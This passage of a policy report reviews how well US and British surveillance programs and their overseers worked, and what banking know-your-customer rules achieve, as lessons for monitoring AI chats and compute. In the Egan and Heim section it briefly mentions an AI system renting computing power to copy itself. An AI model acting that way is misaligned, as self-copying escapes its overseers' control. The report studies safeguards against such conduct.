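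The reviewers also used different standards. The officials who cited 54 plots were counting contributions, and a program can contribute to a case that would have ended the same way without it. The board asked what would have happened otherwise, and then whether the gain justified the intrusion. Anderson also considered alternatives, but he assessed whether the powers were useful and left proportionality to others. These differences may explain some of the disagreement over phone metadata. The agencies' roles may also matter. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, runs its own investigations and can use bulk data directly, whereas the NSA passed its leads to the FBI, which often had the information already.

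### The limits of the evidence

All these reviews depended on cases the agencies supplied, and an agency that wants to keep a program will presumably submit its best ones. This makes the negative findings more convincing than the positive ones. If the strongest 12 cases for Section 215 contained only one arguable discovery, the rest of its record is unlikely to be better. Sixty good British examples can show that a power is sometimes useful, but not how often, or how much effort it wastes. The NSA's low opinion of the successor program deserves particular weight because the agency was arguing against its own budget.

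Secrecy limits outside researchers even more. Bergen and colleagues note that the Drug Enforcement Administration trained some agents to conceal the role of a unit that analysed metadata, so a public court file may leave out how an investigation really began. Reviewers with security clearances can read the secret files, but the public has to trust their description of them.

A program might also deter attacks, which would then not appear in any case file. Deterrence is a weak defence of Section 215 before June 2013, when hardly anyone outside the government knew it existed, though plotters may have avoided phones for fear of ordinary wiretaps. Once plotters know about a program, they may switch to a channel it doesn't cover, in which case it catches fewer of them without stopping any plots.

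Large terrorist attacks are rare, so a record of no successes is weaker evidence against a surveillance program than it may seem. If the phone archive would have stopped one plot every ten years on average, the chance that it stopped none in the seven years the board reviewed would be e^(-0.7), or about 50 percent. With 95 percent confidence, seven years without a success rule out only rates higher than about one plot every 2.3 years. The record is therefore compatible with Brand's view that the archive might prove useful later.

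It fits the detailed evidence less well. Searches happen much more often than attacks, and reviewers can check whether each one gave investigators new information. The 15 reports from the successor program gave them new information twice. An archive that mostly repeats what the FBI already knows could still be decisive in an emergency, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Although Cook dissented, she wanted the agencies to develop such measures and reassess their programs regularly.

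### What carries over to AI monitoring

The clearest lesson for AI is to judge monitoring by what it adds to what officials could have learned without it. AI companies already keep their users' chats, much as phone companies keep call records, and US investigators with a suspect can obtain a warrant for that person's account. A government copy of everyone's chats would have to improve on that access. It might provide records faster or go back further, but the phone archive had both advantages and produced little. The comparison is weaker where companies delete chats quickly, or where the provider is abroad and won't cooperate.

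The success of Section 702 also supports surveillance that starts with a target. It is evidence that reading selected people's communications can reveal plots, and citing it to justify collecting everyone's prompts would be a mistake.

But the results of the Section 215 program don't show that searching all prompts would fail. Chats include what people wrote, and a request for help with a pathogen may be incriminating in a way that a phone call's date and length are not. NSA analysts also had to start with a suspicious number and were not allowed to search the whole archive for people who behaved like terrorists, so the program never tested that method. AI now makes such searches cheap. The nearest precedent is GCHQ's search for malware in bulk traffic, which worked in at least some cases, but malware's technical signature can be identified much more exactly than a person's intentions.

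The phone programs provide even less evidence about compute monitoring. They searched for a few unknown people among hundreds of millions, whereas a register of large data centres lists a small number of expensive sites that stay in one place.

The problem of rare events does apply to AI monitoring, and is worse there. If monitoring aims to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, years without one will not show whether it works. A government could instead record how often a register reveals a large training run that officials had not already found through satellite images, permits or company announcements. It could also record how often flagging an account uncovers a threat that the company or the police would otherwise have missed. It would need to keep these figures from the start, and someone other than the agency running the monitoring would need to choose which cases to examine.

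## How well oversight bodies constrained surveillance

An outside oversight body can restrain a surveillance agency only if it can find out what the agency is doing and make it stop. In the United States, much of this work has fallen to the federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviewed the phone-records program. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves warrants in advance, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints.

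| Body | Can it inspect the systems? | Can it bind the agency? | Can it publish? | Could a hostile government disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Rarely; it relies on what the government reports | Yes | Only after the government declassifies its opinions | Its judges are hard to remove, but the government can withhold their opinions |
| US oversight board | Yes, with security clearances | No | Yes, except for classified material | Yes, and the president did so in January 2025 |
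| British commissioner | Yes, through inspectors | Yes, by refusing warrants | Yes, though the prime minister can cut sensitive passages | Removal normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament |
| British tribunal | It can demand the agencies' files | Yes | Yes, with some parts kept secret | Parliament could change its powers |

### The FISA Court's interventions

From May 2006, the FISA Court let the NSA search its archive of phone records only with numbers that had a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. But every day an NSA computer compared incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested the agency's analysts. In January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them had met the court's standard, according to one of its orders (FISA Court 2009).

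Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem that month, after it had lasted two years and eight months. Judges had to renew the program about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, so they had approved it roughly ten times without knowing how it worked. In a memorandum, the U.S. government (2009) admitted that the NSA had described the alert list inaccurately, but asked the court to leave its order unchanged because repairs were under way. Judge Reggie Walton refused, and from 2 March the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search from, except when someone's life was in immediate danger. The NSA continued collection throughout and regained the power to approve numbers itself that September.

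The agency later told the court that no single person there had fully understood the system's technical design. That makes deliberate deception less likely, but it also means judges who relied on the agency's descriptions could not have learned the truth by asking better questions.

The 2011 case concerned "upstream" collection under Section 702, in which the NSA takes messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. In a letter of 2 May 2011, the government told the FISA Court for the first time that this collection took in whole "transactions", which can contain several messages. If one email in a transaction contained a target's address, the NSA got the others too, including some between Americans. The NSA had been collecting transactions this way since Section 702 began in 2008.

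The NSA estimated that it might be collecting as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year, The Japan Times (2013) reported. That was about one in 4,500 of the roughly 250 million internet communications the agency was acquiring, according to Lawfare's figure for the total. Judge John Bates ruled in October that the NSA's rules for handling these messages violated both the statute and the Constitution. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. The law gave the government 30 days to fix the problem, and by 31 October new rules restricted access to the messages most likely to be domestic, according to a later FISA Court opinion.

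One of the new rules banned analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans. In October 2016, five years after the ban began, the government told the court that analysts had broken it far more often than previously disclosed. The NSA's inspector general and compliance staff had found the searches. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised an institutional "lack of candor" and delayed the program's annual approval. In spring 2017 the NSA ended "about" collection, which had taken in messages that mentioned a target's address but were neither to nor from the target. It also said it would delete most of the upstream messages it already had. Congress banned "about" collection in 2024.

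People inside the government found all three faults, and the court learned of them two and a half to five years late. Once it knew, it got changes within weeks or months, because the NSA could not lawfully continue without its approval. The court did worse on the more basic question of whether the phone program was legal. For years it heard only the government's side and kept approving the program, which two appeals courts later held Congress had never authorised.

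### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI receives a small part of the Section 702 data, covering about 3 percent of targets in 2025, and can search it for information about Americans without a warrant. The yearly counts come from the government's own statistics. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gives the last three, and a separate ODNI fact sheet gives the 2022 figure.

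| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021. In 2023 it began counting each search term once, however many times agents had used it, and revised the 2021 figure to the one in the table. The same change cut the 2022 count from about 204,000 to 119,383. But searches fell by well over 90 percent from 2021 to 2022 by either method, so the change in method explains very little of the drop.

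The 2021 figure is also unusually high because about 1.9 million of that year's search terms came from an effort to find potential victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. The FBI's systems also overcount, since they record a batch of 50 searches as 50 searches for Americans even if only one concerns an American.

The largest fall in FBI searches for Americans followed changes that the FBI made in the summer of 2021. Its software had searched Section 702 data by default, but after the changes agents had to choose to include that data and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, made many of the FBI's newer rules compulsory and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. According to ODNI, it also required the Justice Department to review every FBI search for an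 American within 180 days and the FISA Court to appoint outside advisers when it reviews the program. Changing the software's default probably reduced searches more than any of these legal rules did, although the court's published criticism and an approaching renewal vote gave the FBI good reasons to change it.

Some of the searches had been clear abuses. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless searches for protesters across the political spectrum, 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, members of Congress and journalists. Justice Department audits uncovered much of this.

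The low counts since 2024 omit some searches. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents find Americans' messages without anyone counting the search, recording a reason or approving it. The department said it had shut the tool down in early 2025. In March 2026, according to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the FISA Court found that the FBI was using another tool of the same kind, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The true number of searches in 2024 is therefore probably impossible to recover. The official count rose by 34 percent in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase, but the 2025 figure is incomplete too.

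The court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cited official talking points that the New York Times had obtained. The government appealed instead, according to *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, complained in a speech that earlier governments had worked with the court to fix such problems (Congressional Record, 2026).

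The public can't judge who is right, because the opinion of 17 March is still secret. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked in a letter for its release within 15 days (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*). The administration missed that date in May and the legal deadline of 180 days in September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion. The government is able to meet the legal deadline, since a year earlier it had published the previous annual opinion after 178 days (ODNI, 2025).

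### The Moalin ruling

Ordinary courts publish their rulings and hear both sides, but they can review surveillance only when a defendant or plaintiff knows about it. Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego cab driver who sent money to al-Shabaab, learned that the government had used the phone archive in his case only because officials cited it when they defended the program in 2013.

In September 2020 a federal appeals court held that the bulk collection had been illegal. The statute required the records to be relevant to an investigation, and the judges did not accept that nearly everybody's calls were relevant. They also thought the program might well have been unconstitutional, but did not rule on that question. They upheld Moalin's conviction because they found that the archive had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

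In September 2020, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had exceeded what the statute allowed, but the program had been over for almost five years. The ruling may discourage a future government from reading another statute as broadly, but it did nothing for the people whose records the NSA had held. An appeals court in New York had reached the same conclusion about the statute in May 2015, while the program was still running, and Congress voted to end it a month later. The timing suggests that a court can add to political pressure if it rules early enough.

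Section 702 has moved even more slowly through the courts. In 2025, about sixteen years after Congress passed the law, a trial court became the first to require a warrant for searches like the FBI's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case then went to appeal for a second time.

### The removal of the oversight board's members

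The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checked the government's claims against classified files and published the results, which the FISA Court could not do. But the board could only recommend changes.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One of the five seats was already vacant, so the board was left with one member and lost its quorum. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton, who had restricted the phone program sixteen years earlier, heard the case and ruled in May that the removals were illegal. He wrote that an unlimited power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

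The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his order in July, so the two men stayed out of office. In October it put the appeal on hold pending the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, as ongoing.

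Because of the delay, winning the case would no longer put Felten back on the board. Under the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), he could have served until 29 January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

The board was legally vulnerable because its founding statute sets six-year terms but does not expressly require the president to have a reason for removing a member. Walton inferred that requirement from the board's purpose. Explicit wording would have helped, but perhaps not enough, since the Federal Trade Commission's statute lists the permitted reasons and the president fired commissioners anyway. Because the board's only real power was to investigate and publish, it lost nearly all of its influence as soon as it lost its quorum.

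### The expiry of Section 702

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Congress renewed Section 702, which has such a clause, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. The clause ought to be a strong restraint, because critics can end the power just by blocking the renewal vote.

That extension was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and House Republican leaders planned to add another 18 months (Holland & Knight, 2026). Members could not agree on whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans, and Congress moved the deadline to 30 April and then to 12 June. Meanwhile, the president chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, to lead ODNI temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The Washington Examiner's *Congress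 misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* reported that hard-line Republicans were also opposed. The law expired on 12 June.

Collection under Section 702 continued as before because the FISA Court had approved another year of it on 17 March, and the 2008 law that created the section keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that American companies must still hand over communications, that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse, and that they remain protected from customers' lawsuits. In 2008 the court interpreted a similar clause in an earlier surveillance law the same way.

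The agencies' effective deadline is therefore 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, so the program could not continue in anything like its present form. Two senior Republican senators also asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president could do that, the expiry date would constrain the agencies much less.

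In November the heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds said the plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes over (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act quickly because he expects "a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. Wyden wants major reforms first, and more than 25 civil-society groups oppose using the defence bill to avoid a separate debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill. The law was still lapsed on 4 December, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared.

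Himes's remark is good evidence that expiry dates shift bargaining power towards reformers. Without an expiry date, supporters of the program could leave the old law in place. Earlier deadlines also brought results. The phone-records power had just expired when Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015, and the power that replaced it expired in March 2020 without a renewal. But the NSA had already shut down that later program as a poor use of money, so the expiry did not end anything the agency wanted to keep.

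Deadlines can also lead to wider powers. The 2024 renewal that made the FBI's new rules compulsory also extended Section 702 to foreign drug trafficking. Nine months of full collection after a lapse is a long time, especially when the only authority for it is an opinion that the public can't read. Expiry also doesn't by itself require the agencies to delete what they have already collected. So far, Section 702's sunset clause has forced Congress to debate the program but has not stopped any of it. If no renewal passes, March 2027 will be the first real test of whether the clause can stop collection.

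### The British commissioner and tribunal

Before the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers alone approved most of the British intelligence agencies' warrants, and separate commissioners checked samples later. Under the Act, a minister signs the warrant and a judge, called a judicial commissioner, must approve it before it takes effect. This arrangement is known as the "double lock". In urgent cases, the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner must review it within three working days. If a commissioner refuses approval, the minister can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose decision is final.

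The American court approves a year of Section 702 collection at a time, without considering individual targets. A British commissioner reviews each warrant, though a bulk warrant can cover a very large number of people. The office that approves the warrants also sends inspectors to the agencies to check how they handle the data.

It still failed to notice a serious problem at MI5, the domestic security service. In early 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had not been following the rules on storing and deleting data in one of its computer systems. Some of its staff had known about the risks for years. Meanwhile, judicial commissioners had approved warrants relying on assurances that the data was being handled properly. Fulford called MI5's handling of it "undoubtedly unlawful" and demanded much closer checks before he would approve further warrants. As in the American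 cases, a judge with real power over the agency had depended on it to report its own failures.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance after it has happened. Anyone can complain without proving that an agency watched them, and the tribunal can demand secret files to check. Under this system, Moalin would not have needed an announcement from officials before judges could look into his case. The tribunal can quash a warrant, order an agency to destroy data and award compensation. But a person who loses learns only that the tribunal has made no ruling in their favour, which can mean either that nobody was watching them or that the surveillance was lawful.

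Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal opened in 2000 and first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015. That case, brought after Snowden's disclosures, concerned British access to NSA data. In October 2016 the tribunal held that the agencies' bulk collection of phone and internet metadata had been unlawful from 1998 until ministers publicly acknowledged it in 2015. The unlawful collection lasted 17 years, much longer than any of the faults the FISA Court dealt with. The government had published rules for the collection by the time of the ruling, and the collection continued.

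Campaigners also took the MI5 case to the tribunal, which in January 2023 found very serious failings at MI5 going back to 2014. It criticised the Home Office for approving warrants without asking about these failings. It declined to quash the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data because doing so would probably harm national security. The tribunal's formal powers are among the strongest of any oversight body, but it is reluctant to use them against a program the agencies depend on.

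Britain's overseers have not faced a direct attack like the one in Washington, so nobody knows how well they would survive one. The prime minister appoints the Commissioner for three-year terms and, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, cannot remove one mid-term without a vote of both Houses. The vote would at least make a removal slow and public, but a government with a solid majority could still win it, decline to reappoint a troublesome Commissioner, or change the law. Parliament already loosened the rules in 2024 for some large datasets in which it thought people had little expectation of privacy.

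### Design features for an AI monitoring authority

An authority that kept records of AI chips, cloud customers or chats would need an overseer of its own. These features seem to have mattered most in the American and British cases:

1. The overseer inspects the systems itself. Judges who relied on an agency's description learned of faults years late. A register of large data centres is small enough for the overseer's own engineers to keep a full copy and check who has looked at it. They would find an archive of a billion people's chats much harder to audit.

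2. The overseer can stop the monitoring. The NSA changed its practices in 2009, 2011 and 2017 because the court could withhold approval, whereas the oversight board needed Congress to act on its advice. An AI authority could have to renew its permission every year, and get a judge's approval before moving from chip counts to customers' names or from names to prompts.

3. The system logs every use of the data, whatever tool the official is using. The FBI's filters escaped the rules because agents could find Americans' messages without making what the bureau counted as a search. AI makes this loophole much larger, since a model could read a million chats and pass on three names without an official typing any search at all. The log should therefore record each file that a person or a program opens. If the authority changes how it counts, it should publish both figures for a few years.

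4. The government cannot dismiss the overseers at will. A rule like Britain's, with a vote of the legislature, would be a reasonable minimum. In the United States the president may be able to fire the members of any board inside the executive branch, so it would be safer to give the job to judges or to an office that answers to Congress.

5. The overseer can publish without the agency's permission. When the government misses a deadline for releasing a ruling, the overseer should be free to issue its own summary. This should be easier for compute monitoring than for espionage, because most of the sensitive material would be trade secrets, which an editor can remove without hiding how the authority behaved.

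6. People can complain without first proving that they were under surveillance. A tribunal on the British model could take complaints from account holders. Cloud and AI companies should be able to contest demands as well, as American companies can before the FISA Court, because they see the demands and their customers usually don't.

7. When the law expires, so does the data. Section 702's transition clause allows nine months of further collection after the lapse. A law on AI monitoring could instead end all collection within a few weeks of its expiry date and require the authority to delete its customer records and any chats soon afterwards, with the overseer checking that it has done so. Chip counts could stay longer, since they reveal little about anyone's private life and a later legislature might want them back.

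## What know-your-customer rules achieve in banking and in computing

Customer records reveal more than chip counts but less than chat logs, and banks have kept them for governments for more than fifty years. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones. American banks now send the government millions of these reports a year. Investigators value the reports, but the system appears to stop very little criminal money, and some lawful customers lose their accounts because of it. KYC for computing could avoid some of these problems because it would involve far fewer customers and much larger purchases, though front companies can get around the rules in either industry.

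### How banks check their customers

The US rules come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Patriot Act of 2001. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, list the duties that these laws impose, which amount to four steps:

1. Identify. The bank collects each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. A company also has to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.
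2. Verify. The bank checks these details against identity documents or databases, and looks harder at customers it considers high-risk.
3. Monitor. Software compares each account's transactions with what the bank expects from that customer, and staff review the alerts.
4. Report. If staff can't explain an alert, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It may not tell the customer.

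Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, suspicious or not. In the early 1970s, $10,000 was worth about $75,000 at 2024 prices. Congress and the Treasury did not change the threshold for half a century, so inflation extended the rule to transactions that were smaller and smaller in real terms, without a vote to widen it. Falling computing costs have the same effect on a fixed FLOP threshold.

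From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the law's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply, as did evasion. Customers began to split large sums across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring, and Congress made that a crime too.

The structuring law later caught many people whose money was legal. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from shopkeepers and restaurant owners because their cash deposits stayed just below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine in ten of the structuring cases it sampled involved money from legal sources. This was function creep, since Congress wrote the law to expose drug dealers and tax cheats, and officials used it to take lawful earnings because structuring was easy to prove. Congress restricted these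 seizures in 2019.

### What investigators get from the reports

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, along with more than 20 million reports of large cash transactions. Its 2024 budget provided for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim. If those staff divided up all the suspicious activity reports, each would have to read about 13,000 a year.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 of them. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. If that rate held for all 19, investigators pursued about one alert in 600. The survey doesn't count cases where an investigator finds a report in FinCEN's database and never contacts the bank, so the true share is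 probably higher than 4 percent. Nobody has published a good figure for how many reports change the outcome of a case.

Law enforcement agencies defend bank reporting by pointing to how often investigators use the reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal agencies and estimated that 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. FinCEN has said the reports were linked to more than a third of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and about a fifth of those into international terrorism. Investigators say the reports help them trace a suspect's money, find accomplices and decide which other records to demand.

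Most investigators can find the database useful even if most reports in it are useless. A report can also be linked to an investigation without having made a difference to it, as reviewers found when they examined the claims for the NSA's phone archive. The bank keeps the underlying records anyway, and an investigator with a suspect can subpoena them. The reports matter most when nobody had a suspect before the bank noticed something, and neither FinCEN's figures nor the 72 percent figure measures how often that happens.

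In a 2020 article, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol tried to measure what anti-money-laundering policy achieves. He compared the criminal money that authorities recover with estimates of what criminals make. He concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover.

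His percentage depends on estimates of total criminal income, which are uncertain because criminals don't report it. If the true total were a tenth of what he assumed, the share would still be under 1 percent. A better objection is that recovering money is only one purpose of the rules. They also help convict people, and they may deter some crimes or make them more expensive. Even so, if the reason for checking nearly every household is to stop criminal money, the rules ought to stop more of it.

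Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has some reason to emphasise the burden. The US figure comes to about $9,500 for each of that year's roughly 4.3 million suspicious activity reports, though the money also pays for identity checks, sanctions screening and much else.

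### Why banks report too much

A bank can face an enormous fine for failing to report a criminal but almost no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay more than $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years while criminals moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. When a bank reports an innocent customer, the law protects it from being sued over the report, and the customer never learns about it.

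Suppose, using invented numbers, that filing a report costs a bank $200 in staff time, and that failing to file one brings a $1 million fine if investigators later discover the crime. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 1 in 5,000, so a sensible bank will file a report that it considers 99.98 percent likely to be pointless. Raising the fine to $10 million lowers the cutoff to 1 in 50,000.

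In a 2007 paper for the International Monetary Fund on "crying wolf", the economist Előd Takáts argued that high fines for failing to report suspicious transactions can make banks' reports less useful. The government relies on banks to identify these transactions because banks know their customers. As fines rise, banks screen less and report more, until investigators learn little from the reports that they couldn't have learned from the raw transactions. Takáts suggested moderate fines and a fee for each report to discourage over-reporting.

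At the price assumed earlier for chats, an AI model could read a year's suspicious activity reports for about $460. Investigators would find more of the useful reports, but they could also examine millions of innocent customers who don't know the reports exist.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also avoid fines by dropping whole groups of customers who look risky, which regulators call de-risking. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home through licensed transfer companies, closed those companies' accounts without anyone having to show that a particular family was financing terrorism. Around 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico told the Government Accountability Office that they limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers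 attracted more scrutiny from regulators. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents aid organisations, found that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers and demands for paperwork, though only about 6 percent had lost accounts.

A government can use the same records to exclude people deliberately. In February 2022 Canada's government invoked emergency powers against truckers who had blockaded Ottawa to protest Covid rules, and ordered banks to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people involved. Banks already knew who their customers were, so they could freeze about 280 accounts within days. The freezes ended when the emergency did. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking the powers, but the ruling came almost two years too late to help any family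 that couldn't pay its rent while its account was frozen.

### The Egan and Heim proposal

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim modeled their proposal on banking's rules but tried to cover fewer customers. They proposed that the US government require "compute providers", mostly cloud companies, to identify and verify only those customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, which they thought had cost about $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time.

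Providers already know how much each customer uses, because they bill by the chip-hour. They can convert chip-hours into FLOP without opening the customer's files, and start the identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold. The provider would then collect:

- the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and senior managers
- the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identification number of key staff and beneficial owners, including anyone who owns at least 25 percent
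- a short description of what the computing is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

Providers would check this information against government registries, keep records of every large sale or refusal, and watch for changes, such as a customer who said it was running a finished model but seems to be training a new one. They would report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profile, which might include being under US trade restrictions, having unclear funding, having strong ties to a country of concern, and requesting far more compute than current leading models need.

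Egan and Heim argue that renting out computing power gives the government more control than selling chips. Once a chip has left the country, officials can't easily get it back, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They therefore oppose a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud services, which they think would push Chinese companies towards their own chips and leave the United States knowing less about them. In a footnote they add that providers should make sure the customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power to copy itself.

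Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can collect a customer's statement of purpose but can't easily confirm it, especially if the customer uses encryption that hides its work. They suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, since training a model and using it tend to require different arrangements. They also expect structuring, in which a customer splits a project among several providers so that each sees only an innocent-looking part. Noticing this would require providers to share information, which US competition law may restrict.

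Splitting a training run across providers at the same time is harder than splitting cash, because chips working on the same model need to exchange data constantly. Splitting it over time is easier, because a developer can save a half-trained model as a file, move it to another provider and carry on. A threshold based on total FLOP misses this unless somebody adds up the compute used at each provider.

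Two parts of the scheme could repeat the problems of the banking rules. If the government fined providers heavily for failing to report a high-risk customer, they would have the same reasons as banks to report every customer they doubted. And "strong ties" could include a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, and many scientists with nothing to hide have one. The high threshold limits the damage because it covers only a few dozen customers, so officials can investigate each report and a wrongly accused company can hire lawyers. If the threshold were a thousand times lower, officials could not investigate every report and the wrongly accused could not afford lawyers.

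### The draft rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department's draft rule for cloud companies covered much smaller customers. Besides requiring reports on foreign training runs, it would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, with no minimum size. In practice, they would have had to ask every customer enough to establish who was foreign. They would also have had to keep each customer's details for two years after the account closed.

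When the Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the draft's training reports lost their legal basis, but the identity checks kept theirs because they rested on an order on foreign hackers that Trump had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. This history matters when judging how safe a narrow rule is, because the identity checks were the broad half of the draft. They had support from both parties' administrations and concerned ordinary cybercrime more than frontier AI.

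### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule now in force checks customers through export law. The United States had long required licences to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent access to the same chip in Malaysia.

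The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

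"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. An operator with three linked data centres therefore can't avoid the rule by keeping each one below the limit. The firm advises operators to consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate from their other computing.

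The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a supplier's deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out KYC checks on their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule doesn't create a national register of customers, but a company that has not checked who its customers are will struggle to show that it lacked knowledge.

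The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already renting out that much before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next, are exempt. The exemption is reasonable, but it means that a customer's headquarters and chip count are no longer always enough to determine whether the rule applies. Someone also has to establish what the chips are doing, and a customer could falsely describe its training run as a recommender. The first compute rule with real force has therefore already created a reason to look beyond metadata.

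The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

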